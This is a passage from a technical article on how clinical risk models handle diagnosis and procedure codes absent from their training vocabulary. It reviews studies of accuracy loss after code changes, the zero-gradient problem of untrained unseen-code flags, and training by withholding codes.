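A logistic regression converts any total into a number between 0 and 1, even if the total is incomplete. In the readmission example, the patient with the ignored code gets a prediction of 4.7%, the same as a patient without the condition whose other inputs are identical, so nobody can tell from the prediction which of them has the condition.

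Many hospital systems display the inputs that contributed most to a patient's predicted risk. An ignored code contributes nothing, so it cannot appear in that list. Ignoring the code can also make the prediction look more certain. A clinician may read a risk of 4.7% as a confident judgment that the patient is safe, whereas 26.9% would have prompted a closer look.

If the software drops an unseen code during conversion, the model's input contains no trace of it. A check for unseen codes therefore has to compare the original codes with the vocabulary before conversion. The "warn" setting in scikit-learn does this, but its message goes to whoever runs the program, and the clinician sees only the predicted risk.

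The hospital can still find the error later by comparing predictions with outcomes among patients who have the new code. For 30-day readmissions, that takes at least a month after the first of these patients go home. It usually takes longer, because the hospital needs more than a handful of patients to distinguish a model error from chance.

### When other inputs carry the same information

Ignoring a code does little harm if the rest of the record already reflects the condition. A patient with severe kidney disease usually has raised creatinine, drugs for the disease and several related diagnoses, so losing one code may change the predicted risk only slightly.

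How much the other inputs make up for an unseen code depends on the weights the model learned while the old code was in use. Suppose kidney disease adds 2.0 to the log-odds of readmission, and the training patients with kidney disease had both a code for it and raised creatinine. The model might give each input a weight of 1.0. If a new code replaces the old one, creatinine still adds 1.0 but the new code adds nothing, so a patient with kidney disease whose other inputs total −3.0 gets a predicted risk of 11.9% instead of 26.9%.

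If the training data had never contained a code for the disease, creatinine would have been the model's only evidence of it. The model might then have learned a weight close to 2.0 for creatinine, provided nearly everyone with raised creatinine had the disease. With that weight, it would predict about 26.9% for the same patient with or without a code. Other inputs can therefore compensate better for a code the model never relied on than for one it relied on in training but no longer receives.

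Diagnosis codes also overlap with one another. In *Patient Embeddings From Diagnosis Codes for Health Care Prediction Tasks*, Steiger and Kroll (2023) randomly removed 10%, 25% or 50% of each patient's diagnosis codes from German outpatient claims and compared predictions from two kinds of input. One had a column for each of the most common diagnoses. The other represented all the patient's diagnoses as a list of up to 100 numbers, using a compression learned from about 9 million patients. Predictions from the compressed lists worsened less when codes were missing, probably because related diagnoses produce similar lists, so the remaining codes can partly substitute for the lost ones.

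That test probably makes unseen codes look less harmful than they are. It removed common and rare codes at random, while the codes that go missing after an update can all belong to one disease. The outcomes also included age, gender and number of consultations, which many codes help to predict, whereas predicting a specific complication may depend on only one or two codes.

Guo and colleagues' transfer to MIMIC also suggests that a model can retain much of its performance using only the remaining data. The software dropped 69% of events, but the Toronto model still reached a mean AUROC of 0.810 over 36 tasks, compared with 0.848 for a model trained on MIMIC itself. They had fitted the final prediction step to MIMIC patients, which helped the model make the best use of the remaining events.

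Procedure codes often have fewer substitutes. Blood tests taken before an operation reflect the patient's health but not what the surgeon plans to do. Of two patients with the same age, diagnosis and laboratory results, one may be about to have a minor repair and the other a major reconstruction. If the procedure code is the only input that distinguishes the two operations, a model that drops it will predict the same risk for both patients.

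## How much accuracy is lost

Several studies have tracked how clinical models perform after a change in coding or a move to another hospital. The loss in performance ranged from almost none to serious. In every study, other things changed along with the codes, so the losses are not due to unseen codes alone.

### The months after ICD-10 arrived

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, examined the October 2015 switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. They used American insurance claims for patients with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead, and matched each patient who developed the condition with a similar one who did not. They trained a neural network only on patients whose prediction date fell before the end of 2013, then computed its AUROC for each month. The AUROC declined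 gradually, and fell fastest from October to December 2015. They plotted the monthly scores but did not state the size of the fall.

The timing suggests that the new code set was responsible, but few of the new codes can have been unseen. Before training, Lee and colleagues converted ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 using CMS's conversion tables. They then cut all codes to the first three characters, which in one data set reduced 6,629 distinct codes to 1,474. I42.0 and its replacement I42.09 both become I42, so the split would not change the network's input. Some codes were probably still unseen, since Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of diagnosis codes had no conversion and 27% had a convoluted one. They do not report how many codes after the switch were new to the network.

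The frequency of familiar codes also changed abruptly. Codes for chronic ischemic heart disease became at least about twice as common after the switch. Every patient in the study already had coronary artery disease, the same condition under another name, so the disease itself had not become more common. Either coders had begun to record it differently or the conversion tables had mapped the older codes to different ones. A network that learned what the codes meant before the switch could misjudge patients after it without triggering an unseen-code flag.

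Records from before the switch to ICD-10 still improved prediction. Lee and colleagues trained a network on only three months of post-switch records, and it predicted heart failure 90 days ahead with an AUROC of 0.618. Adding more than three years of older records, converted to ICD-10 and weighted to resemble the newer ones, raised the AUROC to 0.728. A hospital that discarded its old data after a code change would probably lose more accuracy than one that converted it.

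### A children's hospital model applied to adults

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (March 2026) tested models transferred from a Toronto children's hospital to MIMIC. The mismatch was much larger in this transfer, with 69.8% of events outside the vocabulary. The best transferred model had a mean AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for the best model trained on MIMIC from the start.

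| Task on MIMIC | Transferred model | Model trained on MIMIC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.049 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.048 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.036 |
| Abnormally high hemoglobin | 0.723 | 0.659 | −0.064 |
| Mean of all 13 tasks | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.027 |

The mean AUROC loss of 0.027 looks mild partly because it includes the task of predicting abnormally high hemoglobin, on which the transferred model scored higher than the MIMIC model. Only 88 of about 58,000 admissions had abnormally high hemoglobin, so both AUROCs for that task are imprecise and the difference may be due to chance. Without that task, the mean loss is about 0.035. For pairs of one patient who died in hospital and one who survived, the transferred model gave the survivor the higher risk of death about 12% of the time, and the MIMIC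 model did so about 7% of the time.

As in the PORTER transfer, the researchers also fitted the final prediction step of the transferred models to MIMIC admissions, which would not happen in ordinary use. An unchanged model would have kept a final step fitted to children in Toronto, where 0.6% of admissions ended in death, compared with 3.0% in MIMIC. It would probably have ranked patients less well and predicted far too few deaths. The reported loss therefore understates the loss a hospital would see if it installed the model unchanged.

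However, the same loss may overstate the harm from missing vocabulary. The median age was 7 in the Toronto admissions and 54 in MIMIC, and a model trained on children would have trouble with adults even if its vocabulary covered every event. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from differences in patients and hospitals. The PORTER comparison used the same two hospitals and has the same limitation. The 69.8% covers laboratory tests, drugs and other events as well as diagnoses and procedures.

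### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

Comparing an old model with one trained on current data can show whether the old one has become outdated. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, made this comparison for 242 outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year, they trained one logistic regression on the previous year and another on the current year, then tested both on current-year patients whose data had not been used to train either model. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

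They found shifts in 98 of the 1,010 tasks, or 9.7%. Their lists of affected outcomes give this breakdown by year:

| Year tested | Tasks | Tasks with a shift | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 142 | 10 | 7.0% |
| 2017 | 142 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 2018 | 242 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 242 | 8 | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 242 | 62 | 25.6% |

A one-year-old model was clearly outdated for about one in twenty tasks before the pandemic, but for one in four in 2020, as patients postponed screening and routine visits.

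Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients on whom the older model did worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks. But the search could use the outcome to define a group, such as patients aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer, and a hospital can't identify such a group when it makes its predictions. Still, the gap between 9.7% and 93.0% suggests that a problem affecting only some patients can fail to show up in an overall AUROC.

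Ji and colleagues traced some of the shifts to changes in recording. The clearest case involves the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories in the data switched to a new formula, and its results had a different code. A model trained in 2017 to predict a low result under the old code could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018, but its prediction would count as wrong because the low result was recorded under the new code. Four of the six eGFR outcomes shifted that year. When the researchers merged the six into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients.

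A change in billing rules explains another loss of accuracy. Ji and colleagues defined inpatient consultations by five CPT codes and report that Medicare stopped paying for them in March 2018. The share of Medicare patients with one of the codes in the next three months fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while the share among other patients stayed at 0.4%. On 2019 patients, the 2018 model had an AUROC of 0.741 and the 2019 model 0.760. The 2018 model had learned to predict consultations for patients with heart failure, many of whom were on Medicare.

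In both cases, the codes that changed defined the outcome, so an unseen-code flag on the model's inputs would have missed them. The scan also provides little evidence about the ICD-10 switch, because it did not compare models for diagnosis outcomes until 2018, and the training data for the 2015 models already included three months of ICD-10 data.

### When a model loses a field it relied on

Code changes can also remove information that a model has learned to use. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) trained models on American cancer registry data from 1975 to 2013 to predict whether patients with lung cancer would survive five years. In 1988 the registry introduced new codes for how far a tumor had spread, and the AUROC of newly trained models jumped. The registry dropped those fields in 2003, and the AUROC of several models that had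 relied on them fell sharply.

Models trained only on the latest four years lost the most accuracy once those years no longer included any data from before 1988. Models whose training data went further back avoided the drop, even when Zhou and colleagues trained them on no more patients. These models had been trained on patients without the 1988 fields and had learned to use other information, as the model in the kidney disease example could learn to use creatinine.

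Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of MIMIC-III by Nestor and colleagues, in which the AUROC of models that predicted death dropped suddenly when the record system changed in 2008. Grouping the raw inputs into clinical concepts and training on all earlier years recovered much of the loss. Zhou and colleagues found fairly stable performance in their own tests on the later MIMIC-IV data, but they knew the date of each record only to within three years, which could have smoothed out a sudden drop.

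### Why these studies don't isolate unseen codes

Other things usually change along with the code set. Between 2013 and late 2015, the patients in Lee and colleagues' claims data could have changed in age or severity, doctors could have adopted new treatments, and coders certainly had to learn new rules. Any of these changes can lower a model's AUROC, and moving a model from Toronto to Boston changes the patients, treatments and coding practices all at once.

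The outcomes of patients with new codes may also be harder for any model to predict. Committees often create codes for conditions that doctors have only recently learned to distinguish, and doctors may know little about how those patients will fare. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 for patients whose codes are all familiar and 0.75 for patients with an unseen code. If a model fully trained on the new codes would reach only 0.77 for the second group, the unseen codes account for 0.02 of the 0.10 difference, and the other 0.08 is due to those patients' outcomes being harder to predict.

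Ji and colleagues' scan shows that this problem is common. As a check on their method, they also took the usual approach and compared one model's AUROC in successive years. This flagged 72 tasks, but their main method found no shift in 35 of them. For one blood-clotting test, the 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as badly. Either the outcome had become harder to predict or the scores had varied by chance. Lee and colleagues also tracked a single model's monthly scores, so either explanation could account for the fall they found in late 2015.

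The usual approach of comparing a model's AUROC across years can also miss a real problem. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, which would have reassured anyone monitoring it, but a model trained on 2020 data did even better.

### From affected patients to the average

Serious errors for a few patients may barely change the average error over all patients. This effect is easy to calculate for a score based on a separate error for each patient, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for readmission, 0 for no readmission).

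Let q be the share of patients with an unseen code, and let D be the average extra error among them when the model ignores the code. The other patients' predictions stay the same, so their extra error is zero. The average over all patients is therefore

extra error = q × D + (1 − q) × 0 = q × D

In the earlier readmission example, the true risk was 26.9% but the model ignored a new code and predicted 4.7%. With the correct prediction, the expected squared error for such a patient is

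0.269 × (1 − 0.269)² + 0.731 × 0.269² = 0.197

With a prediction of 4.7%, it is

0.269 × (1 − 0.047)² + 0.731 × 0.047² = 0.246

D is therefore 0.049, a 25% increase in error for these patients. If they make up 1% of admissions, the overall average error rises by only 0.0005. A hospital with an average error of 0.0800 would see it rise to 0.0805 and would probably dismiss the change as noise. If a code replacement affected 10% of admissions, the overall increase would be 0.005.

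D also depends heavily on how strongly the missing code affects risk. The code in this example adds 2.0 to the log-odds. A code that adds 0.5 would raise the same patient's true risk from 4.7% to 7.6%, and ignoring it would give a D of about 0.0008, roughly one-sixtieth of the value in the example. A hospital with many unseen codes may therefore lose little accuracy if most of them are for minor conditions, but it can lose more from a single unseen code for a dangerous condition.

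### Why the same sum fails for AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it has no individual errors to average. In an invented example, patients D and E have a new code that should add 2.0 to their log-odds, but the model adds nothing for it.

| Patient | New code | Outcome | Risk if the model knew the code | Risk if it ignores the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Died | 12% | 12% |
| B | No | Survived | 10% | 10% |
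| C | No | Survived | 9% | 9% |
| D | Yes | Died | 40% | 8% |
| E | Yes | Survived | 30% | 5% |

A model trained on the code ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Its only mistake is to place E above A. A model that ignores the code corrects that mistake by placing E below A, but it also places D below B and C. It ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

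In both cases, D ranks above E among patients with the new code, and A ranks above B and C among the others, so the AUROC within each group stays at 1. The overall AUROC still fell by 0.17, entirely because of pairs with one patient from each group. Multiplying the share of affected patients by the loss within their group would therefore give an estimated loss of zero.

The squared errors, however, can be added across patients. Ignoring the code increases D's squared error by 0.49 and reduces E's by 0.09, an average increase of 0.20. Two of the five patients are affected, so the average increase over all five is 2/5 × 0.20 = 0.08.

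Dividing the transferred Toronto model's AUROC loss of 0.027 by 69.8% does not give the loss per unseen event. A hospital where 1% of patients have an unseen code also cannot estimate its own loss by scaling down the Toronto loss. It needs to measure the model's errors on its affected patients.

### What a clean test needs

A controlled test compares a model's predictions for the same patients with and without a code. The researcher picks codes common enough for the model to learn, then hides them as if they were new. Each patient's age, illness, treatment and outcome stay the same, so a difference in error cannot come from a change in the population or from harder cases.

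A researcher can hide the codes in two ways, which imitate different events. The first is to train the model with the codes and delete them only from the test records. This imitates a code replacement such as the one for dilated cardiomyopathy, where the model relied on an old code that is no longer used. The second is to remove the codes from the training records as well and retrain the model. This imitates a condition that never had its own code, and the loss of accuracy will usually be smaller. Retraining can also change the predictions for patients who never had the hidden codes. Their extra error is then no longer zero, and the researcher has to report it separately.

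Steiger and Kroll made random deletions from German claims, which is close to the first design, but a realistic test should hide related codes together. It should also include some codes with a strong effect on the outcome, since we would learn little about them from an average over hundreds of minor codes.

The test also needs enough affected patients. In the readmission example, the extra squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across patients. With 100 affected patients, the 95% confidence interval around the average of 0.049 would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. With 20, the interval would include zero, even though the model was predicting less than a fifth of the true risk. If 1% of admissions have one of the hidden codes, a test set needs about 10,000 admissions to include 100 affected patients.

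## How an unseen-code flag works and why it has to be trained

When software finds an unseen code in a patient's record, the hospital can show the flag to people, for example as a note beside the predicted risk that I42.01 was not in the model's training data. This note is correct as long as the lookup works. The hospital can also feed the flag into the model as an input that changes the predicted risk. This second use requires training, because the model has to learn from examples how much an unseen code should change a prediction, and ordinary training data contain no such examples.

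### Forms of flag

Suppose a patient has ten codes, two of them unseen. The flag can take four forms:

- With one bit per code, the two unseen codes get a 1 and the other eight get a 0.
- A yes/no flag for the whole record is 1, because at least one code is unseen.
- A count is 2.
- A weighted share depends on which codes are unseen. If the main diagnosis counts five times as much as each of the other nine codes, the weights add up to 14. The share is 6/14, or 43%, if the main diagnosis is unseen, and 2/14, or 14%, if it is not.

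One bit per code suits neural networks, which can attach the bit to the code's embedding. Kong and colleagues do this, but use 1 for seen and 0 for unseen. A logistic regression has no embeddings, so the developer usually sums the bits into a count or reduces them to a yes/no flag. If the flag's weight is 0.8 and a patient has three unseen codes, a count adds 2.4 to the log-odds and a yes/no flag adds 0.8. The count is more realistic if the codes describe three separate diseases, but it exaggerates the risk if they all describe the same one.

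A weighted share needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the unseen code's own effect, since nobody has estimated that effect. The measure could be the code's position on the claim or the average influence of the familiar codes in the same branch of the code system.

### The zero gradient

In a logistic regression, let u be 1 for a patient with an unseen code and 0 for everyone else, and let v be the flag's weight. The log-odds are

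s = b + w·x + v·u

where b is the intercept (the starting value before any inputs), x stands for the patient's other inputs and w for their weights. The predicted risk is p = 1/(1 + e^−s). Training looks for the weights that minimize the log loss. For a patient with outcome y (1 for readmission, 0 for no readmission), the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this loss with respect to s is p − y, and s rises by u for each unit increase in v. Adding up over all training patients gives the gradient for v:

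gradient = Σ (p − y)·u

No training patient has an unseen code, so u is always 0 in training and the gradient for v is 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so v stays where it started. If v starts at 0, the flag has no effect. If v starts at a random value such as 0.3, a patient with an unseen code whose other inputs total −3.0 gets a predicted risk of 6.3% instead of 4.7%, for no medical reason. A neural network has the same problem, because the gradient for any weight that multiplies u also contains the factor u.

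Many developers add a penalty, λv²/2, to discourage large weights. The gradient for v is then λv, and each training step of size η multiplies v by (1 − ηλ). With ηλ = 0.001, v halves about every 693 steps, so a random starting value shrinks to nearly zero.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this decay in published language models (*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*). One of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 251 tokens (words or word fragments) with embeddings close to zero, and none of these tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of its training text. Nearly all of their embeddings had a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², while the embeddings of tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. The shrinkage closely matches what the formula predicts from the model's training settings.

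Standard software can create this kind of flag without training it. In R, tidymodels' *step novel* adds a category for new values, but according to its documentation, the category has no data points when the developer prepares the model. *Novel Levels in Held-Out Set(s)* shows the result in a small regression. The new category has its own column, but its prediction is 0.989, the same as for the baseline category.

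Reversing the values doesn't solve the problem. If a record-level bit is 1 when all codes are familiar, it is 1 for every training patient, and the model can't distinguish its weight, v, from the intercept. Suppose the best fit requires the two to sum to −5.0. An intercept of −5.0 with v = 0 fits as well as an intercept of −2.5 with v = −2.5. Gradient descent without a penalty splits the total evenly if both start at 0, because their gradients are always equal. For a patient with an unseen code, the bit is 0, so the −2.5 is no longer added. Log-odds of −3.0 become −0.5, and the predicted risk rises from 4.7% to 37.8% solely because of an arbitrary split. With one bit per code, the sum of the bits varies between patients, but in training it always equals the number of codes, so the model still can't learn what an unseen code means.

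Models that both read and predict codes are a partial exception. Some health-record foundation models learn by predicting the patient's next event, and training then lowers the probability of codes that never occur. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the embeddings of unseen codes change, but the change carries no medical information. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on logic puzzles with 100 tokens held out, and the held-out tokens' embeddings became nearly identical. The models then had trouble telling the unseen tokens apart.

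### Withholding codes during training

The remedy is to treat some familiar codes as unseen while the model trains. For a yes/no flag, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset of the codes in the training data, say 5% of them.
2. In every training record with one of these codes, blank out the code's column and set u to 1. In a neural network, replace the code's embedding with a shared "unseen" embedding.
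3. Train on all the patients for one pass through the data.
4. Restore the withheld codes, draw a new subset and repeat.
5. After training, restore every code and turn the flag on only for codes outside the vocabulary.

The gradient for v is now the sum of p − y over patients with a withheld code. If the model predicts 60 readmissions among them and 100 occur, the gradient is −40, and training raises v. Without a penalty, v settles where the predicted number of readmissions among flagged patients equals the observed number.

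Redrawing the subset prevents v from depending on one draw. Suppose a single draw puts the flag on 1,000 patients, 600 of whom have the same common heart-failure code. The flag's weight will then mostly reflect heart failure. A fixed draw would also leave the model without weights for 5% of its codes, including that one. With 20 passes and a new 5% of codes drawn each time, the developer withholds each code once on average, although about 36% of codes (0.95^20) are never withheld. If the software fits the whole model at once, the developer can instead stack several copies of the training data, each with a different draw. Because the copies contain the same patients, the software's usual confidence intervals will be too narrow.

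The developer also has to decide which other traces of a withheld code to remove. If the input includes the number of heart diagnoses or the text of each diagnosis, the model can partly recover the hidden code. A trace should stay only if a new code would also have it. For example, a new code has a description but no past death rate. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) addresses the same problem in a program that analyzes sentence grammar. The program can identify a word by the embedding it learns in training or by one learned from other text, so whenever training hides a word, it also hides the second embedding half the time.

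Some models have an "unknown" token that gets a little training even though no codes are deliberately withheld. In *EHR-MPC* (2026), a model for sepsis treatment, unknown events make up 0.01% of the median patient's record, or about 2 events in 20,000. The model therefore has few examples per patient to learn from, and the developer doesn't control which events they are.

### Which codes to withhold

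Kong and colleagues tested seen and unseen labels on surgical and intensive-care records, choosing the withheld codes at random. Every code is then equally likely to be withheld, but common codes still account for most of the flag's training examples. If 5% of codes are withheld in each pass, a code with 1,000 patients adds 50 flagged patients on average, and a code with one patient adds 0.05. The model therefore learns what the flag means mostly from patients with common diseases, although the codes missing from a small training sample are mostly for rare ones.

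Language researchers have long withheld words according to their frequency. Under the word-dropout rule in *Easy-First Dependency Parsing with Hierarchical Tree LSTMs* (2016), training replaces each occurrence of a word with an "unknown" symbol with probability

α / (n + α)

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the training text and α is a constant. *An improved neural network model for joint POS tagging and dependency parsing* (2018) sets α at 0.25. For diagnosis codes, that value would give:

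| Occurrences of the code | Chance of withholding each one | Expected number withheld per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 0.25 |

Every code contributes about the same number of flagged examples, however common it is. Because most codes are rare, the flag is trained mainly on rare codes. Nearly all of a common code's examples stay unflagged.

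A simpler alternative is to replace every code below some minimum frequency with the flag, but *Easy-First Dependency Parsing* points out that, for words, this makes the model ignore much of its vocabulary. *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (2023) withholds only words that occur once, replacing them about 65% of the time in one of its data sets. Codes that occur once are also a good choice for a hospital. By Good–Turing reasoning, their average effect is a reasonable guide to codes that are missing from the training data by chance, but a poor guide to a replacement for a common code, such as I42.00.

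Withholding a whole branch of the code system imitates a replacement better because it also hides the related codes that could substitute for a missing one. Training is therefore likely to give the flag a larger weight. But each pass covers only a few diseases. One draw may hide heart disease and the next eye disease, so v needs many redraws to settle.

The developer can also withhold codes by date. In a data set that runs to September 2026, the codes introduced in October 2024 and October 2025 could each count as unseen for their first year. The flag then learns from codes that really were new, recorded by coders who were still getting used to them. But there are few such codes, and many apply to hardly any patients. Past updates may also differ from the next one. A flag trained on several years of minor additions would be poorly suited to the split of the dilated cardiomyopathy code.

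Eisner, in *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar*, used a similar scheme for newspaper text. He treated each word as unknown throughout the first article in which it appeared. The short lowercase words treated as unknown tended to be common nouns, although short lowercase words in general are most often prepositions. Eisner therefore argues that the unknown words in training should resemble those that will appear in use, rather than words in general. A hospital that follows his method needs a run-in period, because in the first month of any data set every code appears for the first time.

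Withholding too many codes turns the flag on more often in training than in use. If each patient has ten different codes and the developer withholds 5% of codes at random, the flag is on for about 40% of training patients (1 − 0.95^10), while in use it might be on for 5%. Withholding too many codes also affects predictions for patients without unseen codes. A model that often has to predict without the kidney-disease code will give more weight to creatinine, and may then overestimate the risk when both are present. To turn the flag on for 5% of training patients, the developer would withhold only about 0.5% of codes per pass, or 10 out of 2,000.

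*Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (2016) matches the rates in this way. With α at 0.8375, unknown words made up about 2.76% of both the training and validation text. Training with unknown words improved the program's score by only about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. This is weak encouragement for hospitals, although a sentence's grammar usually provides strong clues to an unknown word's role, and a patient's record may contain much less information about an unknown code.

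### An average correction

Take the earlier patient with a total of −3.0 and a true readmission risk of 26.9%, for whom a model that ignores the new code predicts 4.7%. Suppose withholding has given the flag a weight of 0.8. The total becomes −2.2, and the predicted risk is

1/(1 + e^2.2) = 0.0998, or about 10%

The flag has doubled the predicted risk, but the prediction is still less than half the true risk and just short of the 10% threshold at which the nurses phone patients. Another patient with the same total has a new code for a harmless condition. The flag raises that patient's predicted risk to almost 10% as well, although the true risk is 4.7%.

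A flag weight of 0.8 can give the correct average risk for a group while misstating the risk of every patient in it. Suppose 1,000 training patients have withheld codes and a total of −3.0 before those codes are counted. The code adds 2.0 for 240 of them and nothing for the other 760. About 65 of the 240 and 36 of the 760 return to hospital, or about 10% overall. The flag gives all 1,000 patients a 10% risk, so the predictions are well calibrated for the group. Compared with ignoring the codes, the flag reduces the extra squared error per patient by about a quarter, from 0.0118 to 0.0090. The other three-quarters remains because the flag treats the two kinds of code alike.

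A yes/no flag in a logistic regression adds the same amount to the predicted log-odds of every patient with an unseen code, so the order of these patients and the AUROC within the group stay the same. The flag can improve the overall AUROC only by moving the group up or down relative to other patients.

A more flexible model can use the flag to change how it weighs the other inputs. In a logistic regression, the developer can add an interaction, an extra input that equals creatinine when the flag is on and 0 when it is off. In the earlier kidney example, the model added only 1.0 for raised creatinine after a new code replaced the old one, and predicted 11.9% instead of 26.9%. If training gives the interaction a weight of 0.6, the total rises from −2.0 to −1.4 and the prediction rises to 19.8%. Neural networks and decision trees can learn such interactions without the developer specifying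 them. This may be the most useful effect of a flag, because the model can learn to rely more on laboratory results when it has no learned weight for a code.

Even a perfectly trained model of this kind can't distinguish two unseen codes if the rest of the record is the same. For a patient with familiar inputs x and one unseen code, the best it can do is predict

P(readmission | x, flag) = Σ P(code c | x, flag) × P(readmission | x, code c)

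The sum covers the codes that the flag might stand for and weights each code's risk by how likely that code is for a patient with inputs x. If x includes raised creatinine, kidney diseases get more weight, but the model still doesn't receive the code that the coder entered.

Using separate flags for different branches of the code system makes each flag's weight an average over a narrower group of codes. Eisner similarly used different unknown-word symbols for numbers, short words, and longer words with different endings. A hospital could have one flag for unseen circulatory codes and another for unseen eye codes. If their weights were 1.3 and 0.1, the patient in the example would get a prediction of 15% for a new heart code and 5% for a new eye code. Each flag therefore carries a little information about the new code, based on its branch. However, there are fewer withheld codes to train each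 flag.

### Comparison with missing-value indicators

A missing-value indicator is an input set to 1 when a measurement, such as potassium, is absent from the record. Like an unseen-code flag, it marks a gap, and the model learns the average outcome of patients with that gap. Most missing-value indicators need no artificial training examples, because some training patients also lack the measurement. If a measurement was never missing in training, its indicator has the same zero gradient as an untrained flag. When scikit-learn's indicator tool is set to cover only measurements with gaps in training, it stops with an error by default if any other measurement is later missing.

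A missing value can itself be informative. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a severe injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer raises the probability of severe injury. In their simulations, the best possible prediction that used the pattern of missing values was more accurate than the best one that ignored it whenever the pattern contained information about the outcome. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) similarly found, using hospital data, that missing-value indicators generally did better than methods that only fill in an estimate in models that predict central-line bloodstream infections.

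However, the meaning of a missing value depends on how the hospital keeps its records. If a nurse starts phoning relatives to ask about blood thinners, a missing answer is no longer such a strong sign of a severe injury. Catoire and colleagues warn that such a change can cancel the benefit of using the pattern of missing values. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) calls it generally dubious, especially in routine health records, to assume that the causes of missing data stay the same.

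Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, show how large a change in recording could be. At one healthcare provider, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults had a COVID-19 vaccination on record, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had been vaccinated. Adding a question to the intake form would have changed the recorded rate without changing anyone's health. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a model with missing-value indicators can keep its learned relationships after a change in recording if two conditions hold. First, the gaps must occur at random or depend only on information that is always recorded. Second, the training data must include the combinations of inputs and gaps that occur after the change, unless the developer makes further assumptions.

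An untrained unseen-code flag fails the condition about training data because it is never on in training. Withholding codes supplies examples with the flag on, but new codes still aren't a random sample of old ones. Committees create codes for particular diseases, and the mix changes from year to year. In September, the flagged patients may mostly have rare diseases that the training sample happened to miss, while in October many of them may have dilated cardiomyopathy. The flag's weight is still 0.8, even though the average risk of the flagged patients has changed.

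Leaving out information about which tests are missing and when staff did them doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models of survival in intensive care on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. They compared each model's C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, with that of the same model trained on weekend patients. The difference was 0.016 for a model that ignored this information and 0.011 for one that used it. With standard deviations of about 0.01, these results are too close to show that either model transfers better, but they don't support the common advice to leave the information out.

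A flag can also come on far more often than it did in training, as it would have in the transfer from Toronto to MIMIC in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*. Suppose a model counts unseen codes and gives the count a weight of 0.8, learned from patients with one or two such codes. If a patient from another hospital has ten, the count adds 8.0 to the log-odds. This raises log-odds of −3.0 to 5.0, a predicted risk of 99.3%. With a yes/no flag of the same weight, the predicted risk would be 10%. A developer who prefers a count can cap it at the highest number that was common in training.

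## A test of seen and unseen labels on surgical and intensive-care records

Kong and colleagues tested an unseen-code flag on hospital records. They hid some codes from a neural network, trained it with a label that marks each code as seen or unseen, and measured its AUROC on patients who had at least one hidden code. They report an average gain of 4.2% across four surgical outcomes from using the label together with a second technique. More than half of that gain comes from one outcome.

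### Patients, outcomes and splits

The first data set covers 38,551 surgical admissions from 2018 to 2021 at a hospital local to the researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. Each admission has a free-text description of the procedure and a set of ICD-10 procedure codes. The outcomes are delirium, dialysis, death within 30 days and a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

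The second data set is MIMIC-III, which contains ICD-9 diagnosis codes and clinical notes from intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The outcomes are death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. For each outcome, the researchers took the admissions where it occurred and sampled an equal number where it did not.

They split the data in two ways. The ordinary split put 80% of admissions in the training set, 10% in a validation set (used to choose between versions of the model) and 10% in the test set. For the unseen-code split, they divided the distinct codes into ten groups for the surgical data and twenty for MIMIC-III, and hid one group in each run. They removed every admission with a hidden code from the training set and used half of these admissions for validation and half for testing, so every test patient had at least one code absent from training.

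| Outcome | Admissions | With the outcome | Ordinary training set | Unseen-code training set | Unseen-code test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
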